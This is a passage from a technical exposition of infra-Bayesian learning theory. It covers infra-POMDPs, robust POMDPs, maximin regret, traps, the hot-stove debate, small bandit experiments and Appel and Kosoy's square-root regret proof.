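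An infra-POMDP defines a law through its copolicies. A copolicy picks an initial distribution from the initial credal set and then a distribution from $T(s,a)$ at each step. This choice at each step may depend on earlier hidden states and actions. Each copolicy, together with the observation map, defines an environment, and the environments from all copolicies generate the law.

The opposite direction needs a construction. Let $\Lambda$ be a crisp causal law.

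1. Collect every environment $\mu$ that is compatible with $\Lambda$. This means that for every policy $\pi$, the distribution over histories that $\mu$ and $\pi$ produce belongs to $\Lambda(\pi)$.
2. Let each state be a pair $(\mu, h)$ of a compatible environment and the history of actions and observations so far.
3. Start with an empty history, and let the initial credal set contain every distribution over the compatible environments.
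4. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $(\mu, h)$, draw the next observation $o$ from $\mu(h,a)$ and move to $(\mu, hao)$. The agent sees only $o$.

Nature chooses the environment $\mu$ once, at the start, and $\mu$ never changes. This works even for quantities that vary over time, such as the wind, because an environment specifies what happens after every possible history. Converting the infra-POMDP back into a law gives exactly $\Lambda$.

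Converting an infra-POMDP to a law and back may not recover the original, and the difference can matter to an agent that randomizes. Infra-Bayesian theory usually defines causal laws for deterministic policies. Such a policy has only one possible first action, so the law is the same whether Nature sets $p$ before or after seeing that action. In the example, the compatible environments therefore include one in which the first action fails, whichever it is, and $p$ stays fixed from then on. The new infra-POMDP guarantees only 3.84, even to an agent that tosses a coin. We can keep the guarantee of 4.29 by making the coin toss an observation that the agent receives from the environment before its first action.

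### Robust POMDPs and the cost of planning

Once part of the state is hidden, static and dynamic uncertainty can differ even for (s,a)-rectangular sets. Suppose a coin either always lands heads or always lands tails. The agent guesses each of two tosses before seeing the result and earns a reward of 1 for each correct guess. There is only one uncertain transition, so the set is (s,a)-rectangular. If the coin is fixed, the agent can guess the first toss at random and then guess the face it saw, which guarantees an expected total reward of 1.5. If Nature can change the coin between tosses, the agent can guarantee an expected total of only 1.

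Bovy and colleagues (2024) give a different (s,a)-rectangular example, in which the agent can guarantee $66\tfrac23$ under static uncertainty but less under dynamic uncertainty. Nature gains nothing by varying its choices when the agent sees the state, because the agent then needs no memory. But if the state is hidden, the agent usually acts on what it remembers, and Nature can exploit this by varying its choices.

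In one classification of six earlier papers on robust POMDPs, two have solution methods for static uncertainty and four for dynamic uncertainty. One of those four, by Saghafian, defines the problem with a single fixed model but solves it with a method that lets the model change. For an agent that cares only about the worst case, a substitution like this never overstates the guarantee but can greatly understate it.

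More recent work also tends to assume dynamic uncertainty. *Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2026) and *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) both use (s,a)-rectangular polytopes from which Nature may choose again at every step. Their models can still represent a fixed quantity with finitely many values if we add a first step in which Nature picks a hidden label that never changes. The process never returns to that step, so Nature cannot choose the label again.

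Adding a label only multiplies the number of states by the number of values the label can take. Planning is harder, because the agent no longer knows which state it is in and may have to act differently after every history of observations. With two actions and two possible observations, there are 8 deterministic plans for two steps, 128 for three and more than two billion for five, though solvers can discard many of them. The general construction from a causal law is far larger. It usually has infinitely many environments, each with more than a million possible histories after ten steps. The construction proves that infra-POMDPs can express every crisp causal law, but it is impractical for planning.

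In an ordinary POMDP, the agent can replace the history with a belief, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states, and plan by recursion over beliefs. With several possible environments, it needs more than one belief. The method in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) keeps a belief for each environment and drops an environment once the observations rule it out. In the example with $p$, the first result rules out one of the two environments.

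But Rasouli and Saghafian (2018), in *Robust Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, show that the set of current beliefs is not enough to choose the best action, even with s-rectangular sets. The worst case is over the total reward, which includes rewards the agent has already earned but may not have seen. Suppose an investor has earned 1 if $p=1$ and nothing if $p=0$, but does not know which is true. The investor must now choose between a sure 0.5 and a bet that pays 0.8 if $p=0$ and nothing otherwise. The sure payment has the better worst case if only future rewards count, because the bet might pay nothing. But when past rewards are included, the bet guarantees a total of 0.8, while the sure payment guarantees only 0.5.

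Rasouli and Saghafian therefore store a number, the "reward-to-reach", with each possible distribution over current states. It is the lowest expected reward for reaching that distribution. It plays much the same role as the constants in the infra-Bayesian update, which also track rewards that future choices cannot change. The recursion then runs over sets of distributions paired with these numbers, while the robust Bellman equation needs only one value per state.

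Bovy and colleagues (2025) compared the time to find a robust policy with the total time to solve each environment separately, using a standard problem in which a rover looks for good rocks on a grid. On a three-by-three grid with one good rock, finding the robust policy took about twice as long when there were two rocks in total, 18 times as long with three and 65 times as long with four. The robust policy's guaranteed reward was close to what the rover could earn if it knew the true environment, and far above the worst result of planning for the wrong environment.

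## What does low regret guarantee for an infra-MDP learner?

An infra-Bayesian learner has to act to find out which of its hypotheses are true, and it loses some reward while learning. Regret measures this loss against a benchmark, so what low regret guarantees depends on the benchmark.

### Maximin regret

Appel and Kosoy divide the learner's life into $T$ rounds. In each round the learner makes a decision $a$, observes an outcome $o$ and collects a reward $r(a,o)$ between 0 and 1. For an infra-MDP, one round is a whole episode. The decision is a policy for that episode, the outcome is everything the agent observes during it, and the next episode starts afresh. The definition of regret uses three objects:

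- **A class of models.** Each model $M$ gives a credal set $M(a)$ over outcomes for every decision $a$.
- **An environment.** The environment $\theta$ gives the actual distribution over outcomes after each history and decision. It is consistent with $M$, written $\theta \models M$, if this distribution always lies in $M(a)$. In that case $M$ is a true model. The environment may change from round to round and react to what the learner did earlier.
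- **A benchmark.** This is the maximin value of the model, $V(M) = \max_a \min_{\mu \in M(a)} \mathbb{E}_\mu[r(a,o)]$, counted once per round.

The maximin regret of a learning algorithm $\pi$ is then

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, M, T) = \max_{\theta \models M} \left( T\, V(M) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta,\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(a_t,o_t)\right] \right).$$

The benchmark is the reward that the learner could have guaranteed if it had known $M$ from the start. In a favourable environment the learner may get more than this, so the difference in the brackets is negative. A learner has low regret if $\mathrm{Reg}$ grows more slowly than $T$, so that the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

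When several models are true at once, as in the tiger example, the learner's reward is the same whichever of them we use to judge it. Suppose the regret is at most $R$ for every model in the class $\mathcal{H}$. Then in any environment $\theta$ with at least one true model,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(a_t,o_t)\right] \;\ge\; T \max_{M \in \mathcal{H}:\, \theta \models M} V(M) \;-\; R.$$

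A courier chooses every morning between a motorway and a back road, and earns 1 for arriving on time. In one model, the motorway gets the courier there on time with probability at least 0.6, and anything may happen on the back road. In another, the back road gets the courier there on time with probability at least 0.8, and anything may happen on the motorway. The benchmark for regret is the highest average total the courier can guarantee under a model, which over 1,000 days is 600 for the first and 800 for the second. If both models are true, a learner with regret of at most 50 on each arrives on time at least 750 times on average. The learner doesn't have to reject the first model to achieve this.

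The models in the class limit how strong the guarantee is. If the motorway is reliable on 95% of days but no model in the class includes this fact, 750 punctual days still satisfy the bound. Adding a more detailed true model can only raise the standard, because shrinking a credal set never lowers its worst case. But a larger class usually takes longer to learn, which makes $R$ larger.

### The best policy in hindsight

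Research on learning against an adversary usually sets a higher standard. It takes what Nature actually did in all $K$ episodes and compares the learner with the single policy that would have earned the most against it. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, examined both standards for stochastic games in which the learner cannot see its opponent's actions. Let $V^{\mu,\nu_k}$ be the expected reward of policy $\mu$ against Nature's behaviour $\nu_k$ in episode $k$. If $\mu^*$ is a policy that guarantees the maximin value $V^*$, then

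$$\max_\mu \sum_{k=1}^{K} V^{\mu,\nu_k} \;\ge\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} V^{\mu^*,\nu_k} \;\ge\; K V^*.$$

Low regret in hindsight would therefore imply low maximin regret. But Tian and colleagues prove that, for episodes of $H$ steps, there are games in which every algorithm has hindsight regret of at least a constant times

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{2^H K},\; K\right\}.$$

Their proof uses a kind of combination lock:

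1. At each step the agent is in room 0 or room 1 and presses button 0 or button 1.
2. A secret code has one bit per step and never changes. If the bit is 0, the correct button is the one with the room's own number. If it is 1, the correct button is the other one.
3. Before each episode, Nature picks at random which of the two rooms is live at each step. Correct buttons take the agent from one live room to the next. After one wrong button, the agent passes only through dead rooms until the episode ends.
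4. Only the live room at the last step gives the high reward.

Because the live rooms are random, the agent sees a random sequence of rooms whether or not it has made a mistake. It learns only from the final reward, so each episode tests one code out of $2^H$. With 20 steps there are more than a million codes. Someone who knew the code would win every time, so the learner's regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes until that number is on the order of a million. Neither unlimited computing power nor a policy that remembers the whole history would help. The game needs only two states and two actions per step, and four actions for the opponent.

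Maximin regret avoids this problem, which is why Appel and Kosoy chose it. Nature could also draw a new code for every episode, and then no policy would open the lock with probability above $2^{-H}$. The maximin value of the game is therefore almost zero, so even a learner that never finds the code has almost no maximin regret.

*Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines an "empirical Nash value", a standard between the maximin value and the value of the best fixed choice in hindsight. It is the maximin value of a game in which Nature may use, in each state, only behaviour that it chose there in one of the $K$ episodes. Suppose a safe option pays 0.5 and a risky one can pay anything from 0 to 1. If the risky option pays 0.6 in half of the episodes and 1 in the other half, the maximin value is 0.5, the empirical Nash value is 0.6, and the best fixed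 choice in hindsight earns 0.8 on average. Low regret requires an infra-Bayesian learner to reach 0.6 only if its class contains a model in which the risky option always pays at least 0.6.

*Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proves that an exponential-time algorithm can keep regret against the empirical benchmark growing only with the square root of the number of episodes. Both papers point out that Appel and Kosoy's benchmark is also weaker because Nature sees the learner's current action, which can lower the maximin value.

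### Traps

Some classes are impossible to learn even by the maximin standard. For example, an agent may have to choose once between two doors. In one environment, the left door leads to a reward of 1 in every later period and the right door leads to no reward. In another environment, the doors are swapped. The agent can learn which environment it is in only by going through a door, and it cannot undo that choice. Whatever probability it gives to the left door, it loses on average at least half of all future reward in one of the two environments.

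A trap is an action or state with permanent bad consequences of this kind, such as extinction in the tiger problem. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* introduces traps alongside learnability. A class is learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each discount factor, whose regret tends to zero for every model in the class as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Regret here is a share of the largest possible total reward. Taking the limit gives the agent time to explore, because early periods count for less. The first 1,000 periods carry nearly all of the weight if $\gamma = 0.99$, but only 9.5% if $\gamma = 0.9999$ and 0.1% if $\gamma = 0.999999$. Opening the wrong door in the tiger problem, however, loses everything at any discount factor.

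Episodes remove traps by restarting the process. A finite class of $N$ models is then learnable, because learning it can be reduced to a bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses repeatedly between slot machines. Each model is one arm, and pulling that arm means following the model's maximin policy for one episode. If the model is true, its arm has an expected reward of at least $V(M)$ in every episode, however Nature varies its behaviour. Algorithms for adversarial bandits, such as Exp3, earn almost as much as the best single arm, with a shortfall of order $\sqrt{TN\log N}$, so the regret on every true model is at most of this order. This bound is useful for ten models but not for a million, and it doesn't cover infinite classes. Appel and Kosoy's bound also grows with $\sqrt{T}$, but it depends on the numbers of states and actions instead of the number of models.

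Without episodes, the agent's moves have to be reversible. The usual condition is that from any state the agent has a policy that reaches any other state with probability 1, whatever Nature does within the credal sets. Kosoy proved that a class of finite models with this property is learnable, even if the states are hidden. The condition is stricter than it would be for an ordinary MDP. For example, a robot that can leave a room only if a person opens the door will get out eventually if the chance of the door opening is always at least 0.1, but if the credal set allows any chance from 0 to 1, Nature can keep the door shut forever.

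Many real problems aren't divided into episodes and involve actions that can't be undone. Neither classical nor infra-Bayesian learning theory has a good account of how an agent should act when there may be traps.

### The hot stove

One hope for infra-Bayesianism was that an agent could learn a single regularity, such as that a hot stove burns, and act on it without modeling everything else. The researcher David Matolcsi argues that low regret does not guarantee even this.

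Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 on each day that it leaves the stove alone, and the rest of the world adds anything from 0 to 10. (Dividing by 11 would bring the rewards into the range from 0 to 1.) The agent's only model includes the burn and leaves everything else open. Its maximin value is 1 a day, which it gets by leaving the stove alone when the rest of the world adds nothing. One possible policy is to touch the stove whenever the rest of the world has added more than 2 a day on average so far, and otherwise leave it alone.

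This policy never has positive regret. If the last touch comes on day $t$, the world has already given the agent more than $2(t-1)$, which is at least $t$ because the agent never touches the stove on day 1. After day $t$ the agent earns at least 1 a day, so its total never falls below the benchmark. But if the world keeps giving it 5 a day, the agent soon burns its hand every day and earns 5 instead of 6. Nature can trigger this behaviour only by giving the agent more than the touching loses, so it never occurs in the worst case. Matolcsi illustrates this with an agent that expects a malevolent world and touches the stove after finding a coin in its pocket, because it has no plan for such good luck.

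The guarantee for ordinary learners has a similar gap, since low regret on every hypothesis doesn't limit what they do after observations that all the hypotheses make very unlikely. Matolcsi thinks that infra-Bayesianism does somewhat better, because a model that explains most of the luck is enough to close the gap. Suppose the world gives a reward of 10 on every day divisible by a square larger than 1 (days 4, 8, 9, 12 and so on). This happens on about 39.2% of days, for an average reward of 3.92. Let the class contain a simpler model in which the stove burns and the world gives 10 at least on the days divisible by 4 or 9, which are a third of all days. An agent that avoids the stove is then guaranteed an average of $3.33 + 1 = 4.33$ under this model. An agent that touched the stove every day would average only 3.92, which would violate its regret bound. The unexplained luck adds 0.59 a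 day, less than the 1 that the agent loses by touching the stove. If it added more than 1, the bound would again allow the agent to burn itself every day.

Matolcsi doubts that it would work to add models, for many values of $c$, in which the stove burns and the rest of the world gives an average reward of at least $c$ a day, because each model has to fix the period over which to average. If the period is, say, 100 days, all the useful models are false in a world whose good and bad spells keep getting longer. Averaging over the agent's whole life would make the models depend on $\gamma$, and the class might then not be learnable. For example, a stove might burn the agent for half of its expected lifetime and produce gold after that. The agent could test this only by spending half its life touching the stove, however close $\gamma$ is to 1.

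Kosoy concedes that the regret bound does not rule out touching the stove, but replies that a natural algorithm would not do it. Such an algorithm might occasionally pick a hypothesis that is plausible given the observations so far and follow an optimal policy for it. It would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made that worthwhile. Whether this holds depends on which optimal policy the algorithm follows, since the wasteful policy above is also optimal for its model. Kosoy looked for a stricter requirement that would exclude such policies, but found that an action that is wasteful under one hypothesis can be right under a narrower one, in which the action causes the good luck.

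That led Kosoy to a second, more tentative reply. With a rich enough class, the agent never finishes learning that the stove is bad for it, because there is always some way touching it might help. Occasional touches would then be a normal part of exploration. Matolcsi accepts that the problem may be unavoidable but still finds it strange that good weather can cancel a guarantee about stoves. The reply about natural algorithms is plausible, but it depends on how the algorithm works, which a proof of low regret does not establish.

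### Two bandit experiments

In 2026, Aryal and colleagues tested their infra-Bayesian agent on two small bandit problems. They measured regret against the best policy for the true probabilities, which is a higher standard than the maximin value.

In the first problem, an unknown mechanism resets each arm's chance of giving a reward of 1 before every pull. The chance stays between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 per pull. Its regret grows by at most 0.3 per pull, when the chances are 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2. An agent that always pulls arm 1 can incur a regret of 0.5 per pull, when the chances are 0.3 and 0.8. The classical agents in this comparison were certain of one corner of the allowed range. As Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian with a uniform prior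 over the range would also choose arm 2.

The agent learns nothing here, and it would stay with arm 2 even if arm 1 gave a higher reward forever. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct, because an adversary could make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its reward. But this behavior follows from giving the agent only one hypothesis. If the class also contained a model in which arm 1 always gives a reward of at least 0.6, and that model were true, a learner with low maximin regret could not stay with arm 2 for a reward of 0.4 per pull.

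The agent does learn in the second problem. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a "risky" world, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of a reward of −1,000. In a "safe" world, it does not. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm pays more often, but takes the worst case over safe and risky worlds. The Bayesian agents in the table always choose the arm with the highest expected reward.

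| Worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 609.6 | 65% |
| 99% safe | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 99% safe | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent learns which arm gives a reward more often and avoids it. In risky worlds, it does as well as a Bayesian agent with a correct prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. Thompson sampling, which picks actions by drawing a hypothesis at random from the agent's current beliefs, hardly helps the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior (median regret 595.2). In safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution makes its median regret about 100 times that of the Bayesian agent.

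These tests have only two arms, two possible pairs of probabilities and no states, so they do not test learning in an infra-MDP. The "trap" in the second problem is not a trap in the learning-theory sense, because the agent can carry on after a catastrophe. The regrets in the table are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the dangerous arm. At that rate, even an agent that always pulled the dangerous arm would see no catastrophe in more than a third of its runs, so 100 pulls are too few to find out reliably whether a world is safe.

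## How is square-root regret proved for an unknown infra-MDP?

Even with two states there are infinitely many infra-MDPs, so the regret bound for Exp3 does not cover the class of all of them. Appel and Kosoy prove a bound that covers all of them at once, given a limit on the total reward. For $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, with $S$ states and $A$ actions, their algorithm has maximin regret of order

$$H\sqrt{S^3 A\,T},$$

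up to logarithmic factors. Four times as many episodes therefore roughly halve the average shortfall per episode. The earlier bound by Tian and colleagues grew as $T^{2/3}$.

As in the definition of maximin regret, the proof treats a whole episode as one decision, the choice of a policy. An infra-MDP $M$ maps each policy $a$ to a credal set $M(a)$ of distributions over trajectories, the sequences of states, actions and rewards in an episode. The result is a very large bandit problem, which the proof splits into two parts. An estimator forecasts what would happen under each policy, and a decision rule uses the forecasts to choose a policy.

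### When a forecast fits a model

The proof measures how far apart two distributions are by their squared Hellinger distance,

$$D^2(\mu,\nu) = 1 - \sum_o \sqrt{\mu(o)\,\nu(o)},$$

which is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they have no outcome in common. For credal sets, Appel and Kosoy use a one-sided version:

$$D(\Psi \to \Phi) = \max_{\mu \in \Psi}\, \min_{\nu \in \Phi}\, D(\mu,\nu).$$

This distance is zero exactly when $\Psi$ lies inside $\Phi$. In the courier's second model, the back road gets the courier there on time with probability at least 0.8. A forecast of 0.9 is at distance zero from this model, since the model allows Nature to choose that probability. A forecast of 0.5 is at squared distance 0.051, measured to the nearest allowed value, 0.8. The distance from the model to a forecast of 0.9 is positive, because the model also allows a probability of 1. Only the distance from forecast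 to model matters for learning. If the forecast lies inside a model's credal set and turns out to be right, the data give no reason to reject the model.

### Earning against finding out

Given the estimator's forecast $\hat M$, a good decision should either earn close to the true model's benchmark or produce data that would show that the forecast is wrong. The fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient measures how well the best decision can do this. It extends a coefficient that Dylan Foster and colleagues defined for models with one distribution per decision.

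Write $f_{\hat M}(a)$ for the forecast reward of decision $a$, and $V(M)$ for the maximin value of model $M$. The learner chooses a distribution $p$ over decisions. An opponent then gives each model a weight $w(M) \ge 0$, with a total of at most 1. The coefficient is

$$\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\hat M) = \min_p \max_w \sum_M w(M)\Big( V(M) - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\big[f_{\hat M}(a)\big] \Big),$$

where the opponent must keep

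$$\sum_M w(M)\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\big[D^2(\hat M(a) \to M(a))\big] \;\le\; \varepsilon^2.$$

The opponent looks for models with high benchmarks that would be hard to distinguish from the forecast under the learner's decisions. "Fuzzy" refers to the weights, since a model at twice the allowed squared distance still counts at half weight. A sharp cutoff would exclude it, leaving the learner with no guarantee for that model.

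The courier's problem is small enough to solve. Let the forecast chance of arriving on time be 0.6 on the motorway and 0.5 on the back road. This fits the first model (at least 0.6 on the motorway) but conflicts with the second on the back road. If the courier takes the back road with probability $x$, the forecast reward is $0.6 - 0.1x$. That is $0.1x$ below the first benchmark and $0.2 + 0.1x$ below the second. For all but very small $x$, the opponent can give the second model a weight of at most $\varepsilon^2/(0.0513x)$, and gives the rest to the first. The shortfall is then

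$$0.1x + \frac{0.2\,\varepsilon^2}{0.0513\,x}.$$

The first term is the loss from exploring, and the second is the loss from not finding out. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the best $x$ is about 0.62 and the coefficient is 0.125. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, they are 0.062 and 0.0125. The coefficient is proportional to $\varepsilon$ here, which leads to square-root regret.

### From estimates to decisions

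The Estimations to Decisions algorithm, also due to Foster and colleagues in its original form, repeats four steps:

1. The estimator issues a forecast $\hat M_t$ for every possible decision.
2. The algorithm finds the distribution $p_t$ that attains the minimum in the coefficient, and draws a decision from it.
3. The estimator receives the outcome and updates.
4. The algorithm drops every model whose total squared distance from the forecasts so far exceeds a limit $\beta$.

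The regret theorem needs two facts about the estimator, each of which may fail with probability at most $\delta$. Its total expected squared distance to any true model must stay below $\beta$. The total amount by which it overstates the expected reward must stay below a second limit, $\alpha$. With $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\beta/T}$, and with $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon$ taken for the worst possible forecast,

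$$\text{regret} \;\le\; 2T\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon + \alpha + 2T\delta.$$

In each round, the expected shortfall is the benchmark minus the forecast reward, plus the forecast reward minus the actual expected reward. The second difference sums to at most $\alpha$ over all rounds. For the first, let $d_t$ be the expected squared distance from the forecast to the true model in round $t$. If $d_t \le \varepsilon^2$, the opponent in the definition could have given the true model full weight, so the difference is at most $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon$. If $d_t = k\varepsilon^2$ with $k > 1$, the opponent could have given it weight $1/k$, so the difference is at most $k\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon$. In both cases the difference is at most $(1 + d_t/\varepsilon^2)\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon$. Since the $d_t$ sum to at most $\beta = T\varepsilon^2$, the first differences sum to at most $2T\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon$.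 If either fact fails, the total shortfall is at most $T$, which accounts for the last term.

If the coefficient is $c\,\varepsilon$ for some constant $c$, the first term equals $2c\sqrt{\beta T}$. The remaining step is to find an estimator for which $\beta$ hardly grows with $T$ and $\alpha$ grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$.

### Accurate but too optimistic

A small $\beta$ would be enough for ordinary models, where a forecast close to the true distribution also gives nearly the right reward, but it is not enough for credal sets. Appel and Kosoy show this with a toy bandit. A true model guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 from some arm. That arm's reward is 0.8 in every round, and the estimator always forecasts 0.9. The model allows 0.9, so the forecast has zero error under the one-sided distance, even though it is 0.1 too high in every round.

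Suppose there is a second arm for which the true model guarantees 0.85 and the estimator also forecasts 0.85. A learner that trusts the forecasts always pulls the first arm and earns 0.8, although it could have guaranteed 0.85. Its regret grows by 0.05 every round, and no observation ever shows a mismatch between the forecasts and the model.

Forecasting the average of past rewards would correct the error in this example, but Nature can exploit that method too. Suppose an arm pays 1 in each of the first 500 rounds and 0 in each of the next 500. The average is still one half at the end, and the forecasts overstate the total reward over the 1,000 rounds by about 347. This overstatement grows in proportion to $T$.

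### A market of forecasters

Appel and Kosoy's estimator for a finite class of $N$ models works like a prediction market with imaginary bettors whose total wealth is 1. Initially, half of the wealth is split equally among $N$ bettors, one for each model. Almost all of the other half belongs to a pessimist, who bets that rewards will be lower than forecast. The tiny remainder belongs to a bettor on the uniform distribution, included only to keep every outcome's forecast probability above zero.

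Let $\zeta$ denote current wealth. For each decision $a$, the market's forecast is the distribution $\mu$ that minimises

$$\sum_{M} \zeta(M)\cdot 2D^2(\mu \to M(a)) \;+\; \zeta(\text{pessimist})\cdot \eta\, \mathbb{E}_\mu[r], \qquad \eta = \sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 2}{T}},$$

with the uniform bettor counted among the models. The forecast therefore lies close to the credal sets of the wealthier models, and the pessimist's share pulls it towards low rewards.

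When an outcome $o$ arrives, the bets pay out. Let $\mu_M$ be the distribution in $M(a)$ nearest to the forecast. The wealth of the bettor for $M$ is multiplied by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mu_M(o)}{\hat M(a)(o)}} + D^2(\hat M(a) \to M(a)),$$

and the pessimist's wealth by 1 plus $\eta$ times the difference between the forecast reward and the actual one. If the forecast already lies in $M(a)$, the multiplier is exactly 1, so that bettor in effect makes no bet.

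Total wealth stays the same whatever the outcome. The forecast minimises a smooth convex function, so moving it slightly towards any outcome leaves the function unchanged to first order. This means the wealth-weighted average of the multipliers is 1 for every outcome. No bettor can therefore own more than 1, which gives both of the limits needed for the regret theorem.

**Accuracy.** The bettor for a true model starts with $1/(2N)$, so its wealth can grow by a factor of at most $2N$. If the forecast is at expected squared distance $d$ from the true model, the expected value of 1 divided by that bettor's multiplier is at most $1-d$. It follows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the bettor's wealth grows by a factor of at least $\delta e^{D}$, where $D$ is the sum of these squared distances over all rounds. Combining the two gives

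$$D \;\le\; \ln\frac{2N}{\delta}.$$

With $\delta = 0.01$, this is 12.2 for a thousand models and 19.1 for a million, however many rounds there are.

**Optimism.** The pessimist starts with about half of the wealth and can at most double it. Let $g_t$ be the forecast reward minus the actual reward in round $t$. Since $\ln(1+x) \ge x - x^2$ for $x$ between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$,

$$\ln 2 \;\ge\; \sum_t \ln(1+\eta g_t) \;\ge\; \eta\sum_t g_t - \eta^2 T,$$

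and so the $g_t$ sum to at most $2\sqrt{T\ln 2}$. Allowing for luck in the actual rewards adds $\sqrt{2T\ln(1/\delta)}$. Over 10,000 rounds with $\delta = 0.01$, the market can overstate the expected reward by about 470 in total. A forecast that was 0.1 too high in every round would overstate it by 1,000.

In the toy case, a market with only the true model's bettor and the pessimist would forecast slightly less than 0.7. The arm yields 0.8, so the pessimist slowly loses money to the other bettor. The low forecast is harmless because the benchmark is only the guaranteed 0.7.

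For an infinite class, Appel and Kosoy choose finitely many models such that every model in the class is close to one of them. They then enlarge each credal set to include all distributions within a small distance. If a chosen model is close to a true model, its enlarged version allows every distribution that the true model allows. The enlarged model is therefore also true, and the market argument applies to it unchanged. An ordinary model, with one distribution per decision, could not account for the approximation error in this way.

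### Reducing an infra-MDP to half-spaces

This covering method does not work for the class of all infra-MDPs. A credal set can be any closed convex set, and describing one may take infinitely many numbers. But the learner needs only enough of the model to match its maximin value. Appel and Kosoy therefore replace each infra-MDP with a simpler surrogate. For each step $h$ and state $s$, the surrogate recommends one action and puts one constraint on what follows it:

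$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, r + f_{h,s}(s') \,\big] \;\ge\; c_{h,s}.$$

The function $f_{h,s}$ and the number $c_{h,s}$ take values between 0 and 1. The constraint defines a half-space, the set of points on one side of a flat boundary. After any other action, the surrogate allows every distribution.

The robust Bellman equation shows how to build such a surrogate. The recommended action is the one that attains the maximum, $f_{h,s}$ is the maximin value of the next state, and $c_{h,s}$ is the maximin value of the current one. Every distribution that the original model allows after the recommended action satisfies the constraint, because the maximin value is a minimum over those distributions. The surrogate is therefore true whenever the original is. By backward induction from the last step, the constraints also guarantee the original maximin value to a learner that follows the recommendations, so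 low regret on the surrogate implies low regret on the original.

The tiger problem can be set in three-year episodes, with no discounting and all rewards divided by three. The guaranteed value of a living population is then 0.333 in the last year, 0.6 in the second and 0.831 in the first. In the first year, the surrogate's recommended action is managing, and its constraint is that the expected reward plus 0.6 times the survival probability is at least 0.831. Managing gives a reward of 0.267, so the survival probability must be at least 0.94, as in the original. In the second year, the recommended action is doing nothing, and the survival probability must be at least 0.8. The surrogate omits the upper limit of 0.92 on that probability and everything about managing in the second year.

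Dividing the rewards by three satisfies a condition that Appel and Kosoy call 1-boundedness. It requires that nature have at least one way of behaving under which every policy's expected total reward, from any point of the episode onwards, is at most 1. This keeps all maximin values between 0 and 1. If the reward at each step can be as large as 1, dividing every reward by $H$ meets the condition, but the regret bound in the original units is then larger by a factor of $H$.

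### Where the factors come from

A surrogate has $S+1$ numbers for each of the $HS$ pairs of step and state, or roughly $HS^2$ in total. The limit $\beta$ grows with this total, as $HS^2\log T$ plus smaller terms. To achieve this, Appel and Kosoy design a second market, in which each bettor covers one half-space for one step, state and action. They also need a new measure of distance, which adds up the squared distances along the predicted trajectory. Because the data come from the states the learner actually visits, another group of bettors penalises the market for errors in the probabilities it assigns to states.

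The coefficient supplies the remaining factors. The proof adds a bonus to the forecast value of each state at each step, to reward exploration. Let $P$ be the forecast probability of reaching the state at that step, and let $\gamma$ be an exchange rate between information and reward. The bonus is at most $2A/(\gamma P)$, so a rarely visited state can carry a large one. Its expected cost is $P$ times this, or $2A/\gamma$, because the probability cancels. Adding up all $HS$ pairs and a small term for the start gives $2(HSA+1)/\gamma$. The cost of information adds $\gamma\varepsilon^2$, and the best choice of $\gamma$ gives

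$$\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon \;\le\; 2\sqrt{2(HSA+1)}\;\varepsilon.$$

The bonuses in this argument depend on how often the policy reaches each state, and the policy depends on the bonuses. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem resolves this circularity by guaranteeing that some policy is consistent with the bonuses it produces.

Putting this into the regret theorem, with $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\beta/T}$, gives a bound of order

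$$T \cdot \sqrt{HSA}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{HS^2}{T}} \;=\; H\sqrt{S^3 A\,T}.$$

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret bound for three-year tiger episodes is $12\sqrt{T}$, so the bound on average regret falls below 0.1 after 14,400 episodes. With ten steps, ten states and five actions, this takes 50 million episodes. These are upper limits, so the algorithm may learn much faster, but they are weak guarantees for problems of realistic size.

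### How tight and how practical?

No algorithm can improve on $\sqrt{T}$, because the class includes ordinary bandits, for which that rate is the best possible. It is less clear whether the dependence on $H$, $S$ and $A$ can be improved, and the general lower bound that Appel and Kosoy derive from the coefficient is too loose to settle this. The bounds compare as follows, leaving out logarithms and the estimator's error.

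| Coefficient shrinks like | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | $T^{1/2}$ | none |
| $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | $T^{3/4}$ | $T^{1/2}$ |
| $\varepsilon^{1/3}$ | $T^{5/6}$ | $T^{3/4}$ |

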